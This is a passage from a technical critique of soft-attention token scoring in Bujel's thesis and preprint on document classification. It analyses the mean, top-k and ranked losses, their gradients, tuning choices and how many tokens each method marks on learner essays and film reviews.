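The maximum loss has the same weakness. A sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. In a negative document whose highest score is s, the maximum loss is s², and its gradient with respect to x is 2s²(1 − s). The table compares this gradient with that of cross-entropy, which doesn't shrink toward zero at high scores.

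| Highest score in a negative document | Maximum loss | Its gradient | Gradient with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The squared error pulls a score towards 0 only very weakly where the score is most wrong. AdamW compensates for gradients that are small throughout training, because it rescales each parameter's steps, but it doesn't correct the imbalance between documents in a batch. A document with a highest score of 0.5 still has about 13 times as much influence on x as one with a highest score of 0.99.

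This flattening is a good explanation of why scores stay at 0.99 once they are there. It doesn't explain how they got there.

### Problems with the idea of untrained scores

Bujel's explanation assumes that tokens other than those with the lowest and highest scores are largely untrained. This doesn't follow, because the same parameters produce every token's score. On the hedging sentences, the minimum and maximum losses also trained only two scores per sentence directly, yet with β = 1 nearly all of RoBERTa's scores apparently followed the sentence label. When self-attention has made the token vectors similar, lowering the highest score should lower most of the others too. That didn't happen in long negative documents, but the small number of directly trained tokens can't be the whole reason.

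Over-marking doesn't closely follow document length. Precision and recall in the preprint imply that weighted soft attention marked about 91% of the tokens in the BEA 2019 essays, which average 213 words, and about 84% in the FCE essays, which average 441. If low coverage were the only cause, the shorter essays should be less affected. This comparison is only weak evidence against a simple effect of length, because the two collections also differ in other ways.

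The essays also violate the maximum loss's assumption that negative documents contain no evidence. A negative label means that the writer is an advanced learner, and advanced learners make mistakes too. According to the thesis, human annotators marked 9% of the tokens in the advanced FCE essays and 17% in the beginners' essays, and the figures for BEA 2019 are 5% and 20%. Training therefore raises the score for the same kind of error in some essays and lowers it in others. This can't be the main cause of over-marking, though, because the film reviews have no marked evidence in negative documents and the classifier over-marks them at least as much.

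A conflict between positive and negative documents wouldn't produce scores of 0.99 anyway. Suppose the scorer couldn't tell documents or tokens apart and gave every token the same score s. If half the documents are positive, the minimum and maximum losses average

s² + ½(s − 1)² + ½s².

This loss is smallest at s = 0.25, where it equals 0.375. At s = 0.99 it is 1.47. If one token in each document, such as a comma, scored 0 and so satisfied the minimum loss, the best common score for the rest would be 0.5. A scorer that had learned nothing about the evidence should therefore score tokens at or below the threshold.

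### Where the scores started

If scores stay close to their initial values, they depend largely on the starting weights. x_i is a weighted sum of 100 hidden units, each between −1 and 1, plus a constant. The thesis states that the starting weights came from a normal distribution but doesn't give its standard deviation. If it was 0.02, a common choice for transformers, most x_i would start between −0.4 and 0.4, and most scores between 0.40 and 0.60. Scores that had hardly moved would then be near 0.5, not 0.99.

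However, such a narrow spread is hard to reconcile with the published scores. A score of 0.99 requires an x of 4.6. In each step, AdamW typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.00001 in the thesis. Twenty epochs of 1,200 film reviews in batches of 32 come to 750 steps, so each weight could move by about 0.0075. The absolute values of 100 starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 add up to about 1.6, and training could add roughly 0.75. Even with every hidden unit at its limit, x would be about 2.4 and the score about 0.91. If the preprint used the same settings, the starting weights must have been larger.

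The idea that scores stay near their initial values could still hold if the starting weights were larger. PyTorch, the software library that Bujel used, has a default standard deviation of 1 for normal starting weights. With this default, the x_i would have a standard deviation of up to 10, and many scores would be close to 0 or 1 before training began. The flat ends of the sigmoid would help keep them there. This might also explain why some low scores look arbitrary. In the *Jack Frost* sentence, "be" scores 0.99 the first time it occurs and 0.04 the second.

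However, the normal distribution is symmetric, so a run should be as likely to start with mostly low scores as with mostly high ones. In the preprint, weighted soft attention found between 83% and 93% of the human-marked tokens on each of the four datasets, averaged over three runs. No run can have marked almost nothing, because the average would then be at most about 67%. If every dataset used the same three sets of starting weights, all three runs would start high by chance one time in eight, and less often if the weights differed between datasets. Chance could therefore explain the high scores, but training may also have pushed them up.

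### Experiments that could separate the causes

The easiest test would be to record the scores in negative documents before the first training step and after each epoch. If the scores start near 0.99, the initial weights cause the high level. If they start near 0.5 and rise, some part of training raises them, and too little training can't be the explanation.

A stronger version would change the constant in x_i so that most scores start training at about 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99, with everything else the same. If the final scores depend on the starting level, that would support Bujel's claim that scores stay near their initial values. It would be refuted if the final scores were 0.99 in all three cases.

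Testing whether coverage matters is harder, because a loss that reaches more tokens usually changes their targets as well. One experiment in the thesis added the sum of all squared scores to the loss, which pulls every score towards 0. With a weight of 0.1, token-level F1 rose from 6.43% to 10.40% on one set of film reviews and from 7.09% to 15.43% on the other. So scores can come down when each has its own loss. But this loss also lowers the scores of real evidence in positive documents, and its benefit could come from the downward pull rather than from reaching more tokens.

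Training on negative documents can avoid this problem. The maximum loss already implies that every score in them should be 0, so training more of those scores towards 0 increases coverage without introducing a new target. An experiment could train 1, 10 or 100 scores in each negative document and leave the losses for positive documents unchanged. Each version could be run once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, averaging the loss over the trained scores to keep its total weight the same.

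If training more of the scores reduces over-marking in negative documents, even with the squared error, that strongly supports Bujel's explanation. If cross-entropy stops the over-marking with only one score trained, the flat end of the sigmoid was the obstacle. Replacing Longformer with an LSTM on the same reviews would then help show how much the similarity of transformer token vectors contributes.

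## Training the scores with a mean or a top-k rule

Bujel's remedy for over-marking was to train more of the scores. The classifier keeps its label, minimum and maximum losses, and each variant adds one more loss, so that training reduces

L1 + γ(L2 + L3) + γ′L_added.

Bujel's 2022 thesis proposes four added losses, and Bujel's 2023 preprint proposes a fifth. For one document with label z and average token score s̄, they are:

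| Variant | Added loss |
|---|---|
| Regularised | Σ s_i² |
| Mean | (s̄ − z)² |
| Top-k, bottom-k | (average of the top k% − z)² + (average of the bottom k%)² |
| Top-k, rest to 0 | (average of the top k% − z)² + (average of all other scores)² |
| Ranked | average of (s_i − z)² over the top k% + average of s_i² over all others |

None of these losses pulls any score up in a negative document. They differ mainly in how much of a positive document counts as evidence under each loss, which can't be determined from a document label.

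### The squares missing from the thesis

The thesis prints the mean loss and both top-k losses without squares. The printed mean loss, s̄ − z, would not work if taken literally. The label z is constant for each document, so subtracting it does not affect training, and the loss shrinks whenever any score falls. Training would therefore push every score towards 0 in both positive and negative documents. The printed top-k losses have the same fault.

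The tuning results suggest that the program used a square or an absolute value. In one run on the FCE essays, Bujel gave the mean loss a weight of 10 and the minimum and maximum losses a weight of 0.1. The printed formula would have pushed the scores in each essay down with a total force of 10. The maximum loss could have pushed only one score up, with a force of at most 0.2, and the label loss doesn't control the overall level of the scores. Yet token-level F1 was 28.17%, which even with perfect precision requires a recall of 16%, or about nine correctly marked errors in an average essay.

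According to the thesis, its code is in the GitHub repository bujol12/document-classification-transformers, and anyone reproducing the results should take the loss from that code. The table above uses squared terms because the thesis's other losses do.

### Ten tokens under each loss

In one example, a document's ten tokens score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.52. All ten are above the threshold, so the classifier marks them all. The mean score is 0.677. With k = 20%, the top group is the two tokens at 0.95 and 0.90.

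The next table shows how hard each loss pushes each score up (+) or down (−) when the document is positive and every loss has a weight of 1. Each number is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the score.

| Score | Minimum and maximum | Regularised | Mean | Top-k, bottom-k | Top-k, rest to 0 | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.10 | −1.90 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
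| 0.90 | 0 | −1.80 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −1.60 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0 | −1.40 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 0.60 (three tokens) | 0 | −1.20 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0 | −1.10 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| 0.55 | 0 | −1.10 | +0.06 | −0.54 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| 0.52 | −1.04 | −1.04 | +0.06 | −0.54 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

If the document is negative instead, the mean loss pushes all ten scores down by 0.14. The other losses treat the lower eight tokens exactly as before, and the top two change as follows:

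| Score | Minimum and maximum | Regularised | Mean | Top-k, bottom-k | Top-k, rest to 0 | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.90 | −1.90 | −0.14 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −1.80 | −0.14 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 |

These gradients are taken with respect to the score. The sigmoid is nearly flat at its top end, which shrinks the gradients before they reach x_i. A token's score therefore changes more easily near the threshold than near the top, even under the mean loss.

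### A penalty on every score

The regularised loss, the sum of squared scores described earlier, pushes every score towards 0, on the assumption that almost nothing in a document is evidence. The maximum loss is meant to keep the exceptions high, but it acts on only one token per document. With the weights γ = 10 and γ′ = 0.1, which Bujel tried, the two losses would balance where 10(1 − s) = 0.1s, so the highest score in a positive document would be about 0.99. All the other scores would fall to 0 unless the label loss or the shared parameters kept them higher. The classifier is therefore likely to mark one or two tokens and miss the rest of the evidence.

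The loss is also a sum over tokens, while the other losses are averages, so it has a larger effect on longer documents. At γ′ = 0.1, a 512-token text with scores near 1 adds about 51 to the total loss, while the label loss can't exceed 1.

### The mean loss

The average of numbers between 0 and 1 is 1 only if every number is 1. The mean loss is therefore lowest when every token in a positive document scores 1 and every token in a negative document scores 0. Bujel admits that this is "not ideal", but prefers it to requiring most scores to be close to 0, as the regularised loss does.

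Since the loss pushes all the tokens in a document equally, it can't favour "corny" over "the" within one review. It separates them only by how often they occur in positive and negative documents. A small calculation shows where this leads. Let half of a set of reviews be favourable. Each favourable review is 10% words of praise and 90% neutral words, and each unfavourable review is 10% complaints and 90% the same neutral words. Assume for the moment that the scorer looks only at the word itself. Praise occurs only where the push is upward, so its score rises to 1, and the score of complaints falls to 0. If the neutral words all score u, the average is 0.1 + 0.9u in a favourable review and 0.9u in an unfavourable one, and the two squared errors add up to

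(0.9 − 0.9u)² + (0.9u)² = 0.81[(1 − u)² + u²].

This is smallest at u = 0.5. The ranking is perfect, but 90% of the text lies exactly on the marking threshold. In general, u settles at the fraction of positive documents, so if 55% of the reviews were favourable, the classifier would mark every neutral word. In the thesis's four development sets, the fraction is between 46% and 50%.

The word-frequency method that Rei and Søgaard used as a comparison scores words on much the same principle. On sentences from the FCE essays, it had a recall of 86% and a precision of 14%. Given a base rate of 15%, it therefore marked about nine tokens in ten.

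A transformer's token vectors encode context as well as the word, so its scorer can fail in a different way. If each vector encodes whether the whole review is favourable, the scorer can bring the mean loss to zero by giving 1 to every token in favourable reviews and 0 to every token in the others. The scores then copy the document label, as RoBERTa's apparently did on the hedging sentences with β = 1.

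Outside text classification, losses similar to the mean loss are used in learning from label proportions, where the training data are groups of items and only the share of positive items in each group is known. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (2024) distinguishes bag-level methods, which compare a group's average prediction with its known share, from instance-level methods, which fit a label for each item. A model can fit the groups well and still make large errors on the items. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives an example in which the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a model predicts 0.5 for everything. The expected squared error is 1/12 for a single item, but only 1/(12n) for the average of a group of n. For a group as large as a 686-word review, the two errors are about 0.08 and 0.0001.

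The mean loss is in a worse position than these methods because its target isn't a true share, since no favourable review consists entirely of praise. In the ten-token document, a target of 0.2, which is closer to the real amount of evidence, would lower each score by 0.10 instead of raising it by 0.06. Some rationale extractors do use a target of this kind. In *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), one network selects tokens and a second predicts the label from them, and the loss includes the squared difference between the number of tokens selected and a target length, usually a small fraction of the text. The prediction loss then determines which tokens the first network selects. Bujel's thesis uses only the label itself as a target.

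The thesis also describes the mean loss as equivalent to supervising each token towards the document label. This is true for absolute error. The label is at one end of the range from 0 to 1, so all the errors in a document have the same sign, and the error of the average equals the average of the errors. For squared error it is false:

average of (s_i − z)² = (s̄ − z)² + variance of the scores.

In the ten-token document with a positive label, supervising each token gives a loss of 0.1258, which is the sum of the mean loss (0.1043) and the variance of the scores (0.0215). Supervising each token would therefore also push the scores closer together, whereas the mean loss does not depend on their spread.

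### The top-k losses

Bujel introduced the top-k losses because both earlier losses pull all the scores in a document towards the same value, while human annotators mark only a few tokens. The first version trains the top k% of scores towards the label and the bottom k% towards 0. It extends the minimum and maximum losses from two tokens to two groups of tokens, and assumes only that positive documents contain at least k% evidence and at least k% other text. It does not train the scores in between, which in the ten-token example belong to six tokens, all above the threshold.

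Bujel considered this a serious weakness, since 80% of the tokens would receive no training if about 10% were evidence. The final experiments therefore use the second version, which trains all the remaining tokens towards 0. But Bujel set k to 50% in those experiments, which makes the two losses identical because the bottom group then contains all the remaining tokens.

Averaging the two groups separately keeps the larger one from dominating the loss. In a review of 686 tokens with k = 8%, the top group has 55 tokens and the rest 631. For errors of the same size, training corrects the score of each token in the top group about eleven times as strongly as that of each token in the rest. Without the separate averages, the scorer could reach a low loss by giving every token a score of 0.

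The 2023 ranked loss keeps the two groups and squares each token's error before averaging. This changes little in the ten-token document, except that the tokens just below the cut go down fastest. The token at 0.80 goes down at a rate of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the token at 0.52.

Under all these losses, which scores rise depends on the classifier's own ranking. The token at 0.90 goes up and the token at 0.80 goes down, whether or not either is evidence. If each score could move independently, one training step of size 0.5 on the ranked loss would move them to 0.95 and 0.70, widening the gap from 0.10 to 0.25. Further steps would bring the two tokens that started highest to 1 and the other eight to 0. If the token at 0.80 was the only real evidence, training on this document alone would never raise its score again.

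Corrections must come from other documents or from the label loss. Negative documents help most because they lower the scores of neutral words that entered the top group in positive documents, but not the scores of praise words. If the top group already consists of praise words, the scores of neutral words fall to 0 instead of ending up at the threshold, which is an advantage over the mean loss.

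But the losses can also get stuck. Suppose that "movie" makes up 10% of every review, starts with the highest score, and fills the top group at k = 10%. Its score is pulled towards 1 in the favourable half of the reviews and towards 0 in the other half, so it stays at 0.5. Words of praise are outside the top group, so the loss pulls their scores to 0 even in favourable reviews. Raising those scores slightly would increase this loss, so only the label loss can push them up. Something similar may explain why a comma scored far higher than "dumb" in the *Jack Frost* sentence.

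The choice of k is an advance estimate of how much evidence a positive document contains, and it is the same for every document. A favourable review with one sentence of praise gets the same k as one full of praise. If k is too low, real evidence falls outside the top group and training pushes its scores to 0. If k is too high, ordinary words fill the remaining places and training raises their scores.

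### Tuning the weights and k

Bujel tuned the losses on the development sets, with RoBERTa in place of the slower Longformer and one run per setting. The FCE development set has only 51 documents, so differences of a few points there may be chance. For the mean loss, the thesis compares twelve combinations of γ and γ′. Token-level F1 ranged from 21% to 28% on the FCE essays, from 13% to 32% on BEA 2019, from 7% to 13% on reviews with highlighted praise, and from 8% to 16% on reviews with highlighted criticism. Bujel chose γ′ = 1 and γ = 100. (The caption to the results gives different values, which contradict the text.)

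This combination was the best of the twelve on both sets of reviews, but on BEA 2019 it had the lowest document-level F1, 80.37%, while another combination reached 97.23%. Its success on the reviews is surprising because the mean loss has only a hundredth of the weight of the minimum and maximum losses. In the ten-token document, the minimum and maximum losses would push the lowest score down by 104, while the mean loss would push each score up by 0.06. The formulas don't explain why adding a loss with so little weight more than doubled F1 on the reviews.

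The mean loss was also unstable. Over three runs on the FCE test essays, its token-level F1 had a standard deviation of 2.26 points, compared with 0.56 for the top-k loss. On BEA 2019, the standard deviations were 4.97 and 1.15. On the reviews, the two losses varied about equally. Bujel suspects that the mean loss needs extensive tuning and that the chosen weights may suit one particular random start. Another possible reason comes from the calculation with neutral words. If most words score near 0.5, a slight difference between runs can move many of them across the threshold. With absolute error instead of squared error, the scores of neutral words would jump to 0 or 1, depending on which label was slightly more common.

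For the top-k loss, the thesis tries values of k from 10% to 60%. The table gives token-level F1 as a percentage.

| k | Errors, FCE | Errors, BEA 2019 | Praise in reviews | Criticism in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.38 | 15.14 | 11.00 | 11.78 |
| 20% | 16.34 | 22.86 | 10.71 | 12.82 |
| 30% | 19.16 | 19.66 | 11.09 | 13.20 |
| 40% | 24.67 | 27.79 | 11.61 | 14.48 |
| 50% | 21.44 | 25.54 | 11.50 | 15.02 |
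| 60% | 23.54 | 26.53 | 11.45 | 14.63 |

Bujel chose a k of 50%, citing stable results and the intuition of pulling half the tokens towards the label and half towards 0. But 40% did better on three of the four datasets, and 60% did better on both sets of essays. The thesis gives the weight γ′ in this comparison as 10, the value Bujel later settled on. The comparison probably used 1, because the row for 50% is identical to results reported elsewhere in the thesis for a weight of 1.

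Annotators mark far less than half of a document. A high k still gives a better F1 on the essays, for the same reason that marking everything does when the scores are poor. Two crude rules serve as baselines for the tuned results. One marks every token in every document, and the other copies the label, marking every token in positive documents and none in negative ones. For the essays, their F1 can be calculated from the shares of tokens that annotators marked in beginners' and advanced learners' essays. For the reviews, it can be estimated from the F1 of weighted soft attention, which marked nearly every token. That F1 implies that 3% to 4% of all tokens are evidence, or about 7% in the half of the reviews that have highlights, so the 8% listed in the thesis probably describes only that half.

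| | Errors, FCE | Errors, BEA 2019 | Praise in reviews | Criticism in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking everything | about 23 | about 17 | about 6 | about 7 |
| Copying the label | about 27 | about 30 | about 12 | about 14 |
| Regularised loss, γ′ = 0.1 | 21.79 | 13.21 | 10.40 | 15.43 |
| Mean loss, chosen weights | 25.11 | 27.03 | 13.22 | 16.32 |
| Top-k loss, k = 50%, γ′ = 10 | 23.73 | 30.35 | 10.44 | 13.55 |

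Most of the tuned results are no better than copying a correct document label. That doesn't prove the classifiers copied the label, because different sets of marks can have the same F1. But the classifiers could get most of their gain over weighted soft attention by leaving negative documents unmarked, even if they can't find the evidence in positive ones. Only the mean loss beat label copying on both sets of reviews, and by less than three points.

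The comparison also casts doubt on Bujel's decision to drop the regularised loss. Bujel dropped it because its F1 on the essays was lower than that of weighted soft attention, but weighted soft attention scored about the same as marking every token would. On criticism in reviews, the regularised loss did better than the top-k loss used in the final tests. However, the regularised loss was sensitive to its weight. At γ′ = 1, its F1 on the FCE essays fell to 7.79%, which Bujel attributes to lower recall.

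In the 2023 preprint, Bujel and colleagues set k to the percentage of evidence in the positive class. By the thesis's figures, that would be about 17% for FCE, 20% for BEA 2019 and 7% or 8% for the reviews. This fits the meaning of k much better than 50% does, since k affects the targets only in positive documents. Estimating this percentage requires some human highlights, as does tuning on token-level F1, so neither version relies on document labels alone. Someone with no highlights would have to guess k or annotate a few positive documents to estimate it. The preprint gives no results for other values of k, and it introduced the smaller k together with the squared error for each token, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

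## Which tokens each rule marks on long documents

Bujel's 2022 thesis compares weighted, mean and top-k soft attention on learners' essays and film reviews. Bujel's 2023 preprint reruns weighted soft attention on the same data and adds ranked soft attention. The preprint also uses a much smaller k and trains for a fixed 20 epochs instead of stopping early, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

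### The four datasets

Bujel made each FCE document by joining the two essays that a learner wrote in an exam. The positive class is learners who failed, with 26 or less out of 40, and the negative class is those who scored 30 or more. Bujel left out the scores in between. The BEA 2019 essays come from Write & Improve, a website that gives learners feedback on their writing. Their positive class is beginners and their negative class is advanced learners. Grammatical errors are the evidence in both datasets.

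IMDB-Pos and IMDB-Neg contain the same film reviews with opposite labels. The positive class is favourable reviews in IMDB-Pos, where the evidence is praise, and unfavourable reviews in IMDB-Neg, where the evidence is criticism. The highlights come from Zaidan and colleagues, and Bujel took the training, development and test split from Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*.

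| | FCE | BEA 2019 | IMDB-Pos and IMDB-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 722 | 1,120 | 1,200 |
| Development documents | 51 | 280 | 299 |
| Test documents | 66 | 200 | 300 |
| Average length in words | 441 | 213 | 686 |
| Longest document in words | 725 | 655 | 1,935 |
| Documents over 512 words | 16% | 2% | 73% |
| Evidence among development tokens | 13% | 9% | 8% |

Only the reviews are long enough to need Longformer. The test sets are also small, especially for FCE, where one more misclassified document lowers document-level F1 by about 1.5 points. Both studies average three training runs, but the spread between runs doesn't measure how much the results would change with other test documents.

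The review highlights are an imperfect standard because they are incomplete. When DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in 50 reviews, the marks covered 19% of the tokens, compared with 7% for the original highlights in the validation reviews. A classifier can therefore lose precision by marking genuine praise that nobody highlighted.

People also disagree about where evidence begins and ends. In 96 reviews with two annotators each, an annotator's marks had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.69 against the majority vote. A majority presumably means that both annotators marked the token, in which case one annotator left out about 31% of what the other marked.

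### Predicting the document label

The table gives document-level F1 as a percentage.

| Study | Classifier | FCE | BEA 2019 | IMDB-Pos | IMDB-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 thesis | RoBERTa, first 512 tokens only | 90.13 | 95.25 | 88.62 | 87.66 |
| 2022 thesis | Longformer without soft attention | 88.85 | 95.45 | 94.14 | 94.12 |
| 2022 thesis | Weighted | 88.96 | 95.66 | 94.89 | 93.67 |
| 2022 thesis | Mean | 87.86 | 93.91 | 91.58 | 91.80 |
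| 2022 thesis | Top-k | 88.33 | 95.13 | 94.21 | 93.91 |
| 2023 preprint | Longformer without soft attention | 89.29 | 94.39 | 94.42 | 94.60 |
| 2023 preprint | Weighted | 89.34 | 93.79 | 93.41 | 93.52 |
| 2023 preprint | Ranked | 89.10 | 93.49 | 92.63 | 93.92 |

Cutting the reviews off at 512 tokens lowers performance by about six points, while on the essays RoBERTa does as well as Longformer. The added losses have much smaller effects. Mean soft attention is two to three points below the ordinary Longformer on the reviews, but its standard deviation over three runs is 3.78 points on IMDB-Pos and 2.39 on IMDB-Neg, so the difference may be due to chance. Top-k and ranked soft attention never fall more than two points below the ordinary classifier.

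### Marked shares in the 2022 thesis

The thesis reports precision and recall but not the share of tokens each classifier marked. The earlier formula, m = E × R / P, gives an estimate of that share, with the random baseline's precision in place of the base rate E. Because that precision comes from a random sample of tokens, an estimate near 90% could easily be off by two percentage points.

In the next table, the "no information" rows give the precision, recall and F1 of marking every token, and the MAP of random scores. All figures are percentages.

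| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | MAP | Marked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | No information | 14.67 | 100 | 25.59 | 15.86 | 100 |
| FCE | Weighted | 15.07 | 88.63 | 25.66 | 16.86 | 86 |
| FCE | Mean | 17.82 | 61.72 | 27.65 | 18.98 | 51 |
| FCE | Top-k | 20.81 | 42.30 | 27.79 | 18.25 | 30 |
| IMDB-Pos | No information | 3.54 | 100 | 6.84 | 8.44 | 100 |
| IMDB-Pos | Weighted | 3.30 | 84.36 | 6.35 | 7.72 | 90 |
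| IMDB-Pos | Mean | 9.15 | 59.13 | 15.77 | 11.60 | 23 |
| IMDB-Pos | Top-k | 6.63 | 54.47 | 11.82 | 8.66 | 29 |
| IMDB-Neg | No information | 4.13 | 100 | 7.93 | 9.81 | 100 |
| IMDB-Neg | Weighted | 4.04 | 90.41 | 7.73 | 9.83 | 92 |
| IMDB-Neg | Mean | 10.56 | 40.07 | 16.70 | 11.45 | 16 |
| IMDB-Neg | Top-k | 7.93 | 53.39 | 13.80 | 10.55 | 28 |

Weighted soft attention marks 86% to 92% of all tokens, and its F1 is within half a point of the F1 from marking every token. On both sets of reviews, its precision is slightly below the base rate, so a token it marks is no more likely to be evidence than one picked at random.

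The share of tokens that the top-k rule marks depends on k and barely changes between essays and reviews, although the essays contain about four times as much evidence. With k at 50%, the loss pushes half of the scores in each positive document towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. About half the documents are positive, so a classifier that fitted this loss perfectly would mark roughly 25% of all tokens, compared with the estimated 28% to 30%.

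The mean loss does not fix the share of marked tokens in this way. The share ranges from 16% to 51%, and mean soft attention marks more tokens than top-k on the FCE essays but fewer on the reviews. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the mean loss leaves neutral words close to the threshold.

For BEA 2019, the thesis gives a token-level F1 of 16.30 for weighted, 22.64 for mean and 27.32 for top-k soft attention, with MAP values of 22.88, 24.90 and 22.45. The formula doesn't work there, since it gives weighted soft attention an impossible marked share of 110%. The classifier and the random baseline probably ran on different essays, because the classifier's precision of 9% matches the share of errors in the development essays, while the baseline's 12% matches the baseline in the preprint's test results.

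The thesis's captions add to the doubt, since the Longformer results are labelled as development results in one table and as test results in later ones. For FCE, "test" is probably right, because marking every token in the development essays would give an F1 of about 23, and weighted soft attention scored 25.66.

### Fewer marks, but not always better ones

On IMDB-Pos, top-k training nearly doubled the F1 of weighted soft attention. The classifier could have raised the score by finding praise or just by leaving unfavourable reviews unmarked.

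MAP can help to tell these apart. Random scores have a MAP of 8.44% on IMDB-Pos, where praise makes up only 3.54% of all tokens. If unfavourable reviews counted as zero, random scores would have a MAP of about 4%, so the average seems to cover only the favourable reviews, in which about 7% of the tokens are highlighted praise. Leaving unfavourable reviews unmarked therefore doesn't raise a classifier's MAP. The thesis's top-k classifier had a MAP of 8.66%, almost the same as random scores.

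The F1 of top-k soft attention also suggests that it could improve on weighted soft attention without learning where the evidence is. It scored 11.82% on IMDB-Pos and 13.80% on IMDB-Neg. A program that knew every review's label, marked a random half of the tokens in positive reviews and marked none in negative reviews would score about 12.4% and 14.2%. Top-k soft attention may still have learned something about where the evidence is, particularly on IMDB-Neg.

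Mean soft attention learned something about where the praise was in IMDB-Pos reviews, but most of the tokens it marked were not ones annotators had highlighted. Of the tokens it marked, 9.15% were highlighted praise, compared with about 7.1% of random tokens from favourable reviews. Its MAP was about three points above random.

On the FCE essays, where both classes contain errors, the best of the three methods raised MAP from 15.86% for random scores to 18.98%. For single sentences from the same exam, weighted soft attention raised it from 33.95% to 53.91%. The sentence classifier had a label for each sentence, while the document classifier had one label for about 441 words. Training more scores per document doesn't make up for this, because the extra targets come from the same document label.

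### A smaller k in the 2023 preprint

The preprint's results have the same layout.

| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | MAP | Marked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | No information | 14.99 | 100 | 26.07 | 15.91 | 100 |
| FCE | Weighted | 14.81 | 83.35 | 24.81 | 16.17 | 84 |
| FCE | Ranked | 24.51 | 21.33 | 22.23 | 18.82 | 13 |
| BEA 2019 | No information | 12.47 | 100 | 22.17 | 16.68 | 100 |
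| BEA 2019 | Weighted | 12.08 | 88.38 | 21.22 | 16.38 | 91 |
| BEA 2019 | Ranked | 20.12 | 18.53 | 19.11 | 18.55 | 11 |
| IMDB-Pos | No information | 3.72 | 100 | 7.17 | 8.46 | 100 |
| IMDB-Pos | Weighted | 3.58 | 92.39 | 6.89 | 7.81 | 96 |
| IMDB-Pos | Ranked | 10.80 | 20.54 | 14.13 | 11.97 | 7 |
| IMDB-Neg | No information | 4.23 | 100 | 8.12 | 9.90 | 100 |
| IMDB-Neg | Weighted | 4.37 | 93.38 | 8.34 | 10.59 | 90 |
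| IMDB-Neg | Ranked | 15.63 | 27.27 | 19.62 | 16.44 | 7 |

Weighted soft attention again marks nearly every token. Ranked soft attention marks 7% to 13% of tokens, and most of the drop from the thesis's 28% to 30% probably comes from k. With the values of k estimated earlier, marking exactly k% of the tokens in the positive half would give overall shares of roughly 8% for FCE, 10% for BEA 2019 and 4% for the reviews. The actual shares are somewhat higher. Like k, they are larger on the essays than on the reviews, but FCE has a larger share than BEA 2019 despite its smaller k. Because the length of a selection depends partly on the experimenter's choice of k, a short selection is weak evidence that a classifier's scores identify the relevant tokens.

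Ranked soft attention beats the thesis's top-k version on precision and MAP, which are better evidence. On IMDB-Neg, 15.63% of the tokens that soft attention marked were highlighted criticism, compared with about 8.5% of random tokens from unfavourable reviews. Its MAP was 16.44%, compared with 9.90% for random scores. The improvement was smaller on IMDB-Pos. Most of the marked tokens were outside the human highlights even on IMDB-Neg, although some of those may be criticism that the annotators skipped.

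The preprint doesn't include mean soft attention, so nobody has compared it with ranked soft attention under the same conditions. Weighted soft attention did about equally well on the reviews in both studies, so a rough comparison is reasonable. Mean soft attention had a slightly higher F1 on IMDB-Pos (15.77 against 14.13) and a lower one on IMDB-Neg (16.70 against 19.62). Ranked soft attention marked less than half as many tokens and had higher precision on both datasets. Ranked soft attention looks like the better choice for a display that people have to read, but the mean loss might also improve with a target below 1.

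### Marks in individual sentences

The preprint prints the scores for several sentences. Counting the scores above 0.5 gives these totals:

| Sentence | Tokens | Marked by weighted | Marked by ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable review in IMDB-Pos, so no evidence | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Favourable review with praise in the last clause | 33 | 31 | 13 |
| Beginner's essay, sentence with errors | 12 | 12 | 4 |
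| Beginner's essay, sentence without errors | 16 | 14 | 10 |

The first sentence describes a film as "ludicrously conceived". In the second, the reviewer says that people watch Jet Li films for the fighting and that this one "delivers gangbusters on that front". Ranked soft attention marked the whole closing clause and little else, so a reader would quickly find the reason for the label.

The beginner in the third sentence wrote that "we learn more easier too". Ranked soft attention marked "easier" and "too" but scored "more" at only 0.10. The fourth sentence, in which a learner complains that an evening wasn't perfect, is correct English. Ranked soft attention still marked ten of its tokens, scoring the first "was" at 0.99 and the second at 0.00. The ranked loss raises the scores of some tokens in every beginner's essay, whether or not those tokens are part of an error.

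Excerpts in the thesis add the mean loss to the comparison. In one sentence from an unfavourable review, mean and top-k soft attention both gave every token a score near 0. In a sentence from an advanced learner's essay, which has a negative label, top-k again gave only zeros, but mean soft attention gave many tokens high scores, which agrees with its larger share on FCE. In one sentence of praise, mean soft attention missed the evidence completely and marked nothing, while top-k found the right phrase. Bujel selected these excerpts, so they can't establish how often each behaviour occurs.

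### Reading one sentence at a time

Bujel's other approach, compositional soft attention, changes the token vectors instead of the loss. It splits a document into sentences and runs RoBERTa on each one separately. It then puts the token vectors back in order and applies the usual soft attention layer to the whole document. Training adjusts RoBERTa and the soft attention layer together.

Longformer can spread information about the reviewer's verdict across the whole text, so even a comma's vector may encode it. In compositional soft attention, a token's vector can encode information only from its own sentence. A sentence of plot summary is often similar in favourable and unfavourable reviews, which makes it harder for the scorer to give every token the document's label.

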